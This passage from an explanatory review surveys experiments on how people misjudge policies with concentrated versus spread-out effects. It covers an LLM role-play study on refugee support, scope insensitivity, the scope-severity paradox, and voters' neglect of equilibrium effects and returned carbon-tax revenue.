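*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) reports three pre-registered experiments with 1,358 people in Britain and Kenya. Most participants had a short conversation with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In the role-play version, the model asked participants to imagine being refugees in six scenes, such as leaving home or arriving at a border, and to describe what they were thinking and feeling. In other versions, it discussed refugees' emotions, interviewed participants about their own views or corrected misconceptions. One control group talked to the model about cats and dogs, and another read a flyer of facts about refugees.

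The table shows how many points higher the role-play group scored than the cats-and-dogs group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first two rows compare how much each group's answers changed during the experiment.

| Experiment | Willingness to help refugees | Endorsement of refugee policies |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, immediately | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| Kenya, immediately | 12.6 | 6.0 |
| Britain, separate experiment, immediately | 7.7 | 7.6 (not significant) |
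| The same people two weeks later | 5.9 (not significant) | 9.6 (not significant) |

Endorsement of policies, such as giving refugees access to social services, therefore rose as well. It is less clear whether role-play raised it more than plain information did. Role-play raised endorsement by 2.8 points more than the flyer in the first British experiment (p = 0.055) and by 3.9 points more in Kenya (p = 0.24). In Kenya, correcting misconceptions raised endorsement by 6.4 points over the cats-and-dogs conversation, about as much as role-play did. In the separate British experiment, the researchers did not ask for people's views beforehand, which made real differences harder to detect. In the other two, they asked the same questions just before and just after the conversation, so some participants may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

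General impressions of refugees, such as how trustworthy they are, did not change significantly in any of the experiments. Similarly, in Portugal, willingness to admit immigrants changed without a change in beliefs about the effects of immigration. These experiments are only indirect evidence on identifiable victims, because imagining oneself as a refugee is different from learning about a particular refugee.

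### Officials and other professionals

In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" for the strong duty people feel to save identifiable individuals in immediate danger, whatever the cost. In health care, this can shift money from prevention to expensive treatment for known patients. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, declined in 2008 to adopt such a rule because other patients might then go without care.

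In 1990 Oregon ranked treatments for its public insurance programme by cost-effectiveness, and the draft list put capping certain teeth above surgery for appendicitis. After heavy criticism, officials changed their method. David Hadorn, a physician who studied the episode, attributed the problem to the rule of rescue, the urge to save people in immediate danger. But the list ranked treatments, and nobody knew who would develop appendicitis, so the critics may have cared more about how serious and urgent the condition was than about who had it. Jenni and Loewenstein noted in 1997 that many people believed society spends more to save identified lives, but that nobody had tested the possible causes.

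Decisions about hazardous-waste clean-up test more directly whether officials favour identified people. *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, by Viscusi and Hamilton, examined decisions at 130 sites under Superfund, the US clean-up programme. People already living on contaminated land are easier to identify than people who might move there later, but regulators did not distinguish between risks to the two groups. Political factors and biased perceptions of risk largely explained the clean-up targets they set.

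Superfund does favour concentrated risks in another way. As a review from the Independent Institute explains, the law bases priorities on the risk to an individual, not on how many people face it. Suppose 1,000 people at site A each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of developing cancer, and 40,000 people at site B each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. Cleaning up either site costs $200 million. The law gives priority to site A, even though cleaning it up would prevent one expected case and cleaning up site B would prevent four.

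Hamilton and Viscusi (1999), in *How costly is "clean"?*, studied 150 Superfund sites and found that clean-up at most of them would prevent less than a tenth of a cancer case, at a cost of over $100 million per case. Only 14 of the sites had residents, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*. Officials gave too little weight to the number of people at risk, even though often no identified victim distracted them. They may have been following the law, in which case any bias was in the choice of rule.

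The number of people affected may matter more when professionals have something to gain. In *More Affected = More Neglected*, Sah and Loewenstein (2011) studied advisers with a conflict of interest. The advisers gave more biased advice to several recipients than to one, according to Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *More Affected Equals More Neglected* (2011). Financial analysts who publish share recommendations and doctors who write clinical guidelines both advise many strangers. If regulators behave similarly, a lobby may find it easier to obtain a favour that slightly harms millions of people than one that seriously harms a single person.

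### Which side has the faces?

Workers who lose their jobs to a tariff cut are often as anonymous as the shoppers who gain. An economist may predict that the cut will eliminate 2,000 jobs without knowing which ones, and some of the workers may never learn why their employer closed.

Identifying individuals should favour the losers when people know who will lose before the decision, as when a particular factory is due to close. The effect should be stronger if readers see the workers as similar to themselves and do not blame them. Reminding the winners that other people lose from the policy might also help. In seven pre-registered studies, Zitek, Giurge and Smith (2023) found that people who had benefited from unfair treatment were more likely to recognise and correct it when they were aware of a victim. This result may not apply to workers who lose their jobs to cheaper imports, because they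 have not necessarily been treated unfairly.

Stories about individuals give a policy's winners the advantage when the existing policy already has known victims. A patient waiting for an expensive drug can appear on television, while the taxpayers who would fund it each pay a few pence. Even clean air, whose benefits are very spread out, can be linked to one person's story. In 2020 a British coroner found that air pollution had contributed to the death of nine-year-old Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, and campaigners named a proposed clean air law after her. It is harder to tell such stories in favour of self-driving cars, because reporters can name a person killed in a crash but not the people the cars will save.

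Individual victims may also be less common in the news than these examples suggest. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained readers searched 50 English news articles, on topics such as migration and climate change, for passages likely to trigger various biases. They found one for the identifiable victim effect in seven of the articles.

None of these experiments featured an individual who gains from a policy in one version and an individual who loses from the same policy in another. Ostfeld and Mutz named only the people facing deportation. *Easing the heavy hand* found that humanitarian concern could override a sense of threat when news about immigration evoked both, but it did not compare named individuals.

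An experimenter could test this with the worked example by telling some participants about a worker and others about a shopper. But the worker has far more at stake, so the worker's story would probably be more moving even if identification had no effect. It would be fairer to compare two workers. Cheaper sugar might let a sweet factory hire as many people as a sugar farm lays off, at the same wages. If a story about a factory worker moved opinion as much as one about a farm worker, identification would not in itself favour losers, and people's views would depend on whose story they happened to hear.

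## Does an effect seem smaller when it is spread over many people?

People could misjudge the worked example even without hearing about any particular worker or shopper. They might compare a $50 gain with a $15,000 loss and hardly consider that the winners outnumber the losers by 500 to 1. Scope insensitivity is the tendency for judgements to change too little when the number of people affected changes. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2014), in *Scope insensitivity*, treat it as a limit on how well people can value lives by intuition when they judge public policy.

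### Numbers, proportions and shared harm

One explanation is that people perceive numbers of victims much as they perceive brightness. In some experiments, a light has to become four times as intense to look twice as bright. Psychologists describe this with a power function, in which perceived size is proportional to n^β, where n is the actual size. The light example corresponds to a β of 0.5. If β were 1, doubling the actual size would double the perceived size.

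*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes a study of wartime death tolls in which β, the exponent relating a war's perceived size to its number of deaths, was 0.32. At that value, a war with nine times as many deaths seems only about twice as large. When participants saw the tolls as deaths per day, β was 0.99, so perceived size rose almost in proportion to deaths. Their insensitivity therefore depended heavily on how the researchers presented the numbers.

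Two other ideas are easy to confuse with scope insensitivity. One is that people judge help by the proportion of victims it reaches, an idea from Jenni and Loewenstein's work on reference groups. The other is that each person's harm seems lighter when others suffer the same harm. If ten people lose $1,000 each, an observer might think each is hurt less than a single person who lost $1,000.

Even then, the ten losses together could seem worse than the single one. Some researchers make the stronger claim that total concern falls as victims are added. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* distinguishes this decline from compassion that levels off.

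Most of the experiments keep the harm or benefit to each person constant and change the number of people, so the total changes too. In the policy problem, a government spreads a fixed total over more people, so each person's share shrinks.

### Saving lives in large and small groups

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being officials in a small developing country. Two of the programmes they considered would each provide clean water and save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these with programmes for roads and jobs, but never with each other. On a scale from −6 to 6, where positive numbers meant a preference for the refugee programme, the programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp averaged −0.20.

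In a second experiment, 162 students considered sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated its benefit at 6.5 out of 8 for small camps and 4.5 for large ones. They chose to send it 93 percent of the time when the camp was small and 59 percent when it was large. These figures exclude the 17 percent of students who believed the plane would save substantially more lives in a small camp.

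A preference for the small camp could be sensible if riots or reinfection were more likely in a large one. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely. In the first experiment, only one student mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, and some of those seven gave it as a reason to help the larger camp. In the second experiment, students also gave lower ratings to large camps that already had most of the water they needed, where riots should have been less likely.

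In the third experiment, 165 students were asked how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. The diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. About 65 percent of the students required more lives saved for the deadlier diseases, and their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. But much of the apparent bias disappeared when the same students saw three treatments side by side, with the number of deaths each would prevent. More than 60 percent ranked them by lives saved and only about 16 percent by the proportion of deaths prevented.

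*Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two experiments in five rounds, with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the effect sizes (partial eta squared) and which camp participants favoured.

| | Original | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.14, small camp | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, large camp |
| Second experiment | 0.55, small camp | 0.62 and 0.24, small camp |

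The first result therefore reversed three times, while the second held up twice and remained large. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* records the outcome as mixed and lists no other replication. One possible reason for the difference is that the second experiment stated the percentage of each camp's need that would be met. The plane raised that share from 5 to 50 percent in a small camp, and from 5 to 7 percent in a large one. Participants may judge by proportions mainly when the description states them. Ziano and colleagues discuss several other possible reasons, including how participants compare the options, their political ideology and a tendency to put their own country first.

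People sometimes prefer to save a larger proportion of a group even when that means saving fewer lives. In one scenario in *Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006), participants could save 225 of 300 people expected to die in one city or 230 of 920 in another. Nearly half chose to save the 225. This doesn't seem to be simple confusion, because the numbers were side by side and participants who later reflected on the conflict still gave some weight to proportions. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* describes the general preference as widely replicated, and several research groups have reported it.

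In *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking in Policy Preference*, Bartels and Burnett (2011) proposed that people attend to proportions when they see the potential victims as a single group. They showed 30 undergraduates animations of the people or animals at risk. The figures entered the screen separately in one version and moved in formation in the other, but both versions ended with the same picture. On a scale from 0 (save the larger number) to 1 (save the larger proportion), students who had seen the formation averaged 0.56 and the others 0.34.

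A second experiment, with 50 undergraduates, found a similar difference in moral judgements. Both results were statistically significant, but the samples were small and both experiments came from the same two researchers. The evidence for this explanation is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the preference it is meant to explain.

Whether judging by proportions counts against spread-out benefits depends on which comparison people make. The reform in the worked example can look effective if people consider the share of intended beneficiaries it helps, because it helps all one million of them. It looks trivial if they compare the $50 benefit with a household income of $50,000, because the benefit is only 0.1% of that income. The $15,000 cost, by contrast, is a third of the pay of a worker who earns $45,000.

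### Does harm seem lighter when others share it?

The psychologists Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell reported in 2010 that people may judge a crime less severely when it has more victims, an effect they called the scope-severity paradox. In their first study, participants recommended a harsher punishment for a financial fraud with three victims than for one with 30. In the second, participants imagined working for a company that sold tainted food, and were less inclined to report it when more people had fallen ill. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2010), making a victim more vivid partly overcame the effect.

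Their third study used verdicts from 133 US court cases between 2000 and 2009, in which defendants had negligently exposed people to asbestos, lead paint or toxic mould. ABA Journal's *Study Shows Why Caylee Anthony Gets More Press than Mass Genocide* reports that punitive damages, which courts award to punish the defendant, fell as the number of victims rose. Damages for each plaintiff also tended to be lower, but the total can still be higher, since a company that pays each of ten plaintiffs half what it would pay a single plaintiff pays five times as much overall.

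Nobody assigned these cases at random, so something other than the number of victims may have lowered the damages. TUC's *Multiple killers face lower penalties* quotes the journalist Ben Goldacre, who suggested that cases with many victims may involve larger companies with better lawyers, or make it easier for everyone to deny responsibility. Plaintiffs in a large case might also have less serious injuries on average, if some of them would not have sued alone.

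In *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016) tested whether people see less harm to each victim when there are others. They told 127 people about a dentist who went on a fishing trip and postponed appointments for patients in pain. Participants named the smallest compensation they thought sufficient for each patient, and rated their support for suspending or suing the dentist. The table shows the average answers and the total compensation they imply.

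| Patients | Compensation for each | Implied total | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,562 | $2,562 | 5.7 |
| 3 | $981 | $2,943 | 3.2 |
| 10 | $1,444 | $14,444 | 4.2 |

Each patient seemed to deserve less when there were others, but the total for all patients still rose. Support for sanctions fell, as the scope-severity paradox predicts, but it did not keep falling, and the differences between three and ten patients were not significant. Participants also had a fair reason to be harsher on the dentist when there was only one patient, because he could easily have treated one person and still gone fishing.

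Konis and colleagues' next experiment addressed that objection. In its scenario, a financial adviser left work early instead of selling shares, and every client who held them lost $2,500. Leaving early was equally avoidable no matter how many clients he had. The 91 participants rated the harm, betrayal and guilt at 6.3 out of 10 when there was one client and 5.6 on average when there were five (d = 0.54). Whether the five clients knew each other made no significant difference, which suggests that participants were not simply assuming the victims would comfort one another.

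In the last experiment, researchers gave 81 Israeli students false scores on a reasoning test and then admitted the deception. Students who heard that everybody had received false scores rated its immorality at 2.3 out of 5, compared with 2.9 among those who thought they had been singled out. But the researchers told the second group that they had been chosen because of their answers to a personality test, which is arguably more insulting than being the only victim of a random trick.

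These studies partly support one another, because two separate teams found that people made milder judgements when there were more victims. But the later studies had small samples, and several of their p-values were only just below 0.05. The method also affects the results. In four pre-registered experiments with 2,931 people, Geiser (2022) found that participants condemned a greater and a lesser wrong more similarly if they judged the greater one first. People seem reluctant to then condemn the lesser wrong less, perhaps because that would feel like making light of it.

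### Taking a little from many people

The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Jaume García-Segarra and Alexander Ritschel studied how people behave when they can profit by harming a group. Half of the 640 participants in their Big Robber game were "robbers". Each robber could take nothing, 10 percent, a third or half of the earnings of 16 other people. Taking half would give the robber about €100.

Of the 320 robbers, 180 took half, 86 took a third, 47 took a tenth and only 7 took nothing. Yet the same people were fairly generous in games with one partner. *Selfish to the Masses* reports that when they could split €10 with someone who had no way to retaliate, they gave some of it away.

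In *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) replicated the main result of the Big Robber game in another laboratory, at the University of Innsbruck. Of 119 student robbers, 81 took the maximum and nobody declined to rob. In another version, robbers could take everything. Students deciding alone took 69 percent on average and finance professionals took 64 percent. This gap disappeared in nearly all analyses that adjusted for differences such as age and gender.

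It is much less clear that the number of victims was the cause. A robber stands to gain far more than a player who keeps €10 from one partner, and the original researchers' explanation relies on this. If everyone starts with 10 units, a robber who takes half from each of 16 people gains 80. The robber then has 53 percent of the total, and each victim has 3 percent. Someone who keeps all of a 10-unit pot shared with one partner has 100 percent, and the partner has nothing. Robbing the group brings a larger gain and a smaller gap in shares, so people who dislike inequality might do it even if they take every victim into account.

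To isolate the effect of spreading a loss, an experimenter would have to keep the robber's total gain the same. Some robbers could take €96 from one person, and others could take €6 from each of 16 people. If the second group robbed more often, a larger gain could not be the reason. But even this result might reflect a reasonable belief that losing €96 is more than 16 times as bad as losing €6.

The existing results apply more to lobbies than to voters. Like the robbers, sugar growers who seek a higher support price stand to gain at other people's expense, but most citizens who judge the sugar programme have no such gain at stake.

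### Costs should seem smaller too

If an effect seems smaller when it falls on many people, this should apply to costs as well as benefits. Suppose people judge the size of a gain or loss by multiplying the amount per person by n^β, where n is the number of people. In the worked example, the winners outnumber the losers 500 to 1, but each loser loses 300 times as much as each winner gains. The gains will therefore seem larger than the losses only if 500^β is more than 300, which requires β to be above about 0.92. A slight insensitivity to numbers would be enough to make a reform with a net gain of $20 million look harmful.

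The same reform could distribute its gains and losses differently. It might give 2,000 people $25,000 each, or take $30 from each of a million people, without changing the total gain of $50 million or the total loss of $30 million. The table shows the apparent ratio of gains to losses for each combination. The true ratio is always 1.67, and an apparent ratio below 1 means the reform seems to do more harm than good.

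| Gains | Losses | Apparent ratio if β = 0.9 | Apparent ratio if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | Concentrated | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Spread out | Spread out | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Concentrated | Spread out | 3.1 | 37 |

Scope insensitivity would make people too hostile to reforms with spread-out benefits and concentrated costs, and too favorable to measures with concentrated benefits and spread-out costs. It therefore cannot explain a general dislike of change. For example, people with this bias would be likely to welcome a new subsidy for 2,000 firms, even if it cost taxpayers more than the firms gained, and then to oppose its repeal.

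This calculation assumes that people respond fully to the amount at stake for each person. If a loss of $15,000 seems less than 300 times as large as a gain of $50, the total losses will seem smaller too. Someone equally insensitive to amounts of money and numbers of people would still rank the gains above the losses. Insensitivity to the number of people would lead someone to reject the reform only if it were stronger than their insensitivity to amounts, and none of these experiments measured both kinds of sensitivity.

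None of these studies varied how concentrated the gains and losses were while holding both totals fixed. The refugee experiments concerned benefits, and the dentist and adviser experiments concerned harms. The studies therefore don't test the prediction that a single bias distorts how people judge both sides of a policy.

The four combinations in the table would make a good test. Participants would need help with the totals, because people struggle to tell government budgets in the millions from those in the billions, as Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues found in four studies (*Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, 2022). If participants are insensitive to numbers of people, concentrating the gains should raise support for the reform about as much as concentrating the losses lowers it. If they are concerned about whoever loses most, support should fall when the losses are concentrated,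 but there would be no reason for it to rise when 2,000 equally well-off people receive the whole $50 million.

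## Do people overlook benefits that arrive indirectly?

A spread-out benefit is easy to miss if it arrives indirectly. The $50 in the worked example might reach each household as a few cents off dozens of products, with nothing on the receipt to connect the saving to the reform. Other benefits depend on what other people do. A congestion charge gives a driver a quicker journey only if enough other drivers stay off the road. Governments can also return a policy's revenue to the public, often months later and in a separate payment. Costs can be much easier to trace, as when a driver pays the congestion charge on every trip.

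In economics, an equilibrium effect is the part of a policy's result that comes from people changing their behaviour in response to it. Someone who leaves out these effects could undervalue a reform even if they are fully sensitive to the number of people affected. As with any spread-out benefit, though, people could also undervalue the reform without being biased, because they don't know about the effects or reasonably doubt them.

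### Judging only the visible part

In *Thinking About Tax*, McCaffery and Baron tested for the isolation effect, which is the neglect of facts outside the immediate problem. They asked 78 people to imagine a government that spent equal amounts on defence, education, health care, pensions and everything else. Participants chose the fairest taxes for three income groups when the government provided all of these services, and again when it had cut some of them. If the government cut education, health care or pensions, households would have to pay for that service themselves. The table shows the average taxes participants chose, as a percentage of income.

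| | Top group | Middle group | Bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes with no cuts | 33.6 | 22.5 | 11.4 |
| Taxes after all three cuts | 18.9 | 7.5 | −3.9 |
| Taxes plus private costs after the cuts | 23.4 | 19.5 | 26.1 |

Participants kept the gap between rich and poor taxpayers about the same after the cuts, and gave the poorest group a small payment. But private schooling or health care takes a much larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. When McCaffery and Baron added those costs to the taxes, the poorest group paid the largest share of its income. The same participants had wanted that group to pay the smallest share when there were no cuts.

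Participants seem to have known about the private costs without taking them into account. When asked how much the cuts would cost households, they gave answers that were about right on average, and removing those who had underestimated the costs hardly changed the results. However, the question was about fair taxes, and participants never saw the bottom row of the table. Some may have thought their task was only to set taxes.

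Indirect costs can escape notice too. McCaffery and Baron (2006), in *Isolation effects and the neglect of indirect effects of fiscal policies*, found that people preferred "hidden" taxes, such as taxes on businesses, and gave little thought to the price rises that might follow. The preference was stronger when it was uncertain who would end up paying. Prompting people to think about indirect effects weakened this preference without removing it. The preference may be partly sensible, because economists disagree about how much of a business tax falls on shareholders, workers and customers.

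Charities receive more when they offer to match donations than when they offer an equivalent rebate. Suppose one donor gives $10 and gets $5 back, while another gives $5 and a sponsor adds $5. Each donor has spent $5, and the charity has $10 in both cases. Davis (2006), in *Rebate subsidies, matching subsidies and isolation effects*, considers two explanations. Donors may prefer matching, or they may focus on the amount they hand over and neglect the rebate or match that follows.

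The isolation effect should therefore make people undervalue policies with visible costs and indirect benefits, and overvalue policies with visible benefits and indirect costs. The US sugar programme is in the second group because consumers pay for it indirectly, through food prices.

### Voting against a tax that helps everyone

Earlier experiments had found that buyers would rather put a large tax on sellers than a smaller one on themselves, even when sellers passed on the whole tax. But buyers might do this simply because they dislike paying taxes. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) tested whether people reject good policies because they fail to predict how others will respond. The experiment used a simple game in which the researchers could calculate which policy was better, because it is very hard to prove that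 a vote in real politics was a mistake.

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Without a tax, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both would be better off if both cooperated. The proposed tax takes 1 point from anyone who cooperates and 4 from anyone who defects. The table shows how many points a player receives. Three points are worth $1.

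| Player's choice | Other player's choice | Without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 11 | 7 |
| Defect | Defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax lowers the payoff in every row, so it looks harmful to anyone who assumes behaviour will stay the same. But it also makes cooperating the better choice, whatever the other player does (8 points instead of 7, or 2 instead of 1). Without the tax, defecting is better (11 instead of 9, or 5 instead of 3). Two self-interested players will therefore get 5 points each without the tax and 8 each with it.

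This gain of 3 points combines a loss and two gains. If both players kept defecting, the tax would take 4 points from each of them. A player recovers 1 point by switching to cooperation and gains another 6 when the other player switches. Most of the benefit comes from a change in somebody else's behaviour, so a voter who does not expect that change will see the policy as a loss of 3 points.

A voter can expect to benefit from the tax even if not everyone responds to it. Let p be the chance that the other player cooperates without the tax, and q the chance that they cooperate with it. A player who always makes the better choice can expect 5 + 6p points without the tax and 2 + 6q with it. The tax is therefore worthwhile if it raises the other player's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points.

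Dal Bó and colleagues recruited 768 students from Berkeley and Brown. Most played five rounds without the tax, each against a different person. Then 528 students voted on which game to play for the next five rounds, while a computer chose at random for the other 240, the control group. In the control group, students who had started without the tax cooperated 92 percent of the time when the computer imposed it and 16 percent when it did not. The tax therefore raised cooperation by 76 percentage points, well above the 50 needed. In the groups that voted, students earned an average of 7.74 points a round with the tax and 5.90 without it.

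Even so, 53.6 percent of voters chose the game without the tax. After voting but before learning the result, most of them also estimated how often other people would cooperate in each game, and could earn money for accuracy. Students who had started without the tax expected it to raise cooperation by 35 points on average, less than half the true effect. Those who voted against it expected a smaller rise than those who voted for it.

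The vote alone is weak evidence of bias. If all 528 students had voted by tossing a coin, a result at least this far from 50 percent would occur about one time in ten. The link between votes and beliefs is more informative, because random votes would not depend on what students expected others to do. But some students might have voted against the tax for another reason and then given estimates that justified their vote.

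The researchers tested this in a further experiment with 192 students. In the second half, each student's partner was a computer that cooperated as often as certain groups in the main experiment had. Half of the students learned about two groups in which cooperation was 50 percent both with and without the tax. The others learned about groups in which it was 17 percent without the tax and 83 percent with it. Both sets of figures were true, and the researchers assigned them to students at random. They also fixed the students' own choices, so the information could not affect votes by changing how students planned to play.

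Students who saw figures showing no difference between the groups expected the tax to raise cooperation by 20 points, and 76 percent of them voted against it. Those who saw figures showing a large difference expected a rise of 36 points, and just under 42 percent voted against it. Because the figures were assigned at random, this is good evidence that beliefs about other people's behaviour caused many of the votes. It does not show that the first group was irrational, since they relied on true but unrepresentative information. The evidence of a mistake comes from the main experiment, where students expected too little change even without such information.

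The researchers also checked several other explanations. If students preferred the game they knew, those who started with the tax should have voted to keep it, but half of them voted to remove it. The instructions for these students described the difference between the games as a subsidy, so dislike of the word "tax" cannot explain their votes. Nor can concern for other players explain the results, because 59 percent of the students in the follow-up experiment voted against the tax even though their partner was a computer.

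In groups that voted before every round, opposition to the tax fell with experience, from 51 percent in the first vote to 28 percent in the fifth. By then, about three-quarters of the remaining opponents had played the taxed game, and most of those had seen cooperation rise by enough to make the tax worthwhile. Some people evidently needed more than a few rounds of evidence, or voted for reasons the researchers did not measure.

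Everyone in this game faces the same costs and gains, so nobody could oppose the tax out of sympathy for the people it would hurt most. This makes the result easier to interpret but the game less like the policy problem, where a reform may leave 2,000 workers worse off even after everybody has adjusted. The experiment shows that people can undervalue benefits that depend on others' behaviour, but it did not test how they weigh such benefits against a concentrated cost.

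### Changing the policy instead of people's beliefs

Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, repeated the vote with the same payoffs at a laboratory in Valencia and avoided words such as "tax". Only 27.5 percent of the 120 participants supported the change, a share too low to be plausibly explained by random voting.

The researchers then tried to make the policy attractive to people who expected others to keep defecting. Under the tax, a player who cooperates alone gets only 2 points, compared with 5 when both players defect in the original game. The new policies give a player who cooperates alone a prize taken from the defector's points. Ghidoni and colleagues call them priority policies, because some countries similarly give registered organ donors priority on the transplant waiting list. If everyone registers, nobody moves ahead, but more organs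 are available.

| Player's choice | Other player's choice | Tax with priority | Priority without tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 8 | 9 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 7 | 11 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 5 |

A pessimist who plans to cooperate but thinks the other player will defect now expects 7 or 11 points, more than the 5 from rejecting the change. Adding the prize to the tax raised support from 27.5 to 41.7 percent. Removing the tax and offering a larger prize raised it to 70 percent. Most of the increase came from people with mistaken beliefs about how others would behave, as the researchers had predicted.

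The rise to 41.7 percent is easier to interpret than the jump to 70 percent. The tax and the tax with priority contain the same four payoffs in a different order, so participants could not have preferred one because its numbers were larger. Removing the tax, however, makes every number larger. A participant who understood nothing about incentives could still compare the average payoffs, which are 7 points in the original game, 4.5 in either version with a tax, and 7 in the version without one. Some of the jump to 70 percent may therefore come from removing a visible cost rather than from the prize.

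### Carbon taxes that return the money

A carbon tax raises the price of fuel at once, but its effect on the climate depends on millions of people changing what they buy. To make the tax more attractive, many economists favour "fee and dividend", in which the government returns the revenue in equal payments to everyone. Rich households tend to use more fuel than poor ones, so a majority can receive more than they pay. Vora, in *Policy Blind Spots*, cites estimates that between 56 and 70 percent of American households would gain financially.

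Suppose the tax is $50 a tonne, the average household emits 10 tonnes a year, and using less fuel causes no inconvenience. Every household receives a $500 dividend. One that emits 6 tonnes pays $300 and gains $200, while one that emits 14 tonnes pays $700 and loses $200. In general, a household's net gain is the tax rate multiplied by the difference between average emissions and its own. Somebody who overlooks the dividend will think that every household loses.

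Many people do expect to lose. Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed the French public after the Yellow Vest protests, which began in 2018 over fuel taxes. According to Vora, only about 10 percent supported a carbon tax with a dividend. An estimated 70 percent of households would have gained from it, but only 14 percent expected to.

Such a large gap cannot come from people knowing their own circumstances better than economists do, but it could come from distrust. The fuel taxes that set off the protests had not come with an equal payment to every household, so people had some reason to doubt that this tax would. When the researchers gave likely winners information about the policy, only 12 percent became more optimistic about their own finances. If people had merely forgotten to count the dividend, they should have changed their minds more readily.

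Canada and Switzerland offer a better test because both had already returned carbon revenue to residents. Matto Mildenberger and colleagues reported in 2022 that many people in both countries were unaware of their rebates or underestimated them. Telling people the true amount raised support only modestly in Switzerland, and in Canada it may have lowered support, particularly among Conservative voters. Party loyalty seemed to shape views of the rebate more than financial interest did.

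Canada's new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the consumer carbon charge in April 2025, soon after taking office, but kept a carbon price for large industrial emitters. The Conservatives had campaigned for years to "axe the tax". Drivers saw the charge in the price of petrol but received the rebate as a separate payment every three months. The charge's unpopularity fits the idea that people neglect indirect benefits, but inflation was also high when it became unpopular, and the parties disagreed about its wider effects on the economy.

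Vora tried to separate mistakes in reasoning from politics. Participants first chose between abstract policies, with real money at stake. They often gave too little weight to the tax revenue that a policy would return to them. This led them to reject taxes that would have benefited them and to accept subsidies that would have cost them more than they gained. The tasks did not mention climate change, so a political dislike of carbon taxes cannot explain these mistakes.

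Vora then designed a policy with no separate dividend to overlook. Under "carbon penalty and reward", households receive a reward for each tonne they emit below the average and pay a penalty for each tonne above it. At $50 a tonne, the household that emits 6 tonnes again gains $200 and the one that emits 14 tonnes loses $200. In a nationally representative American survey in 2023, 48 percent supported fee and dividend and 83 percent supported penalty and reward. Penalty and reward had more support across the political spectrum, and the difference was largest among people who had neglected returned revenue in the abstract tasks. Adding a few sentences of explanation to fee and dividend raised its support by at most 3 percentage points.

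This is the best evidence that neglect affects opinion on a real policy, although the two proposals differ in more than arithmetic. "Penalty and reward" sounds like a judgment on who deserves to pay, and people may like the idea of punishing heavy polluters. People who consider themselves careful with energy may assume they will get a reward. The wording also changes how many people expect a loss, which can itself affect support. A fuel tax would also be easier to run, because a government can collect it when companies sell the fuel, without knowing who burns it, while rewarding households for low emissions would require measuring those emissions.

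### Results and intentions

People may also pay little attention to how much a policy achieves, even when they have the figures. *Laypeople have difficulty processing efficiency when assessing environmental policies* (Marie, Trad and Strickland, 2025) reports six studies with 2,759 French participants. In one study, the head of a cement company considers capturing carbon dioxide from its factories. In the first version, he cares deeply about the climate, and the project loses €100 million and cuts world emissions by 0.001 percent. In the second, he cares only about profit, and the project makes €100 million and cuts world emissions by 1 percent.

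Participants in this study and three similar ones on other issues rated the well-meant decision as more commendable. That is not clearly a mistake, because people can admire a decision for its motive while preferring the results of another. The figures also imply that the company emits 125 times as much in the second version as in the first, which might have made an attentive reader sceptical.

A later study with 1,105 people is more relevant, because it measured support for policies and varied motives and results independently. The motives of the person in charge substantially affected support, but large numerical differences in efficiency had little effect. People who felt strongly about the environment gave more support to any policy that addressed the problem, regardless of how much it achieved. In the last study, participants paid more attention to efficiency when they were given points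 of comparison and told in words whether the effects and costs were large or small.

These participants did not have to work out an indirect benefit, since the descriptions stated what each project would achieve. They may have struggled to judge whether 1 percent of world emissions was a lot, just as people struggle to tell millions from billions in government budgets. A preference for good motives would still put some spread-out benefits at a disadvantage, because markets often produce them through people who are trying to make money. For example, a manufacturer may cut its prices to win customers from a rival.

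### Does new housing lower rents?

Housing is another case where a benefit depends on how other people respond. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that voters may oppose lifting rent controls because they notice that rents will rise at first but overlook the new homes that higher rents would encourage. They also suggest that voters may expect too much from new roads because they forget that better roads attract more drivers. Their experiment did not test either example.

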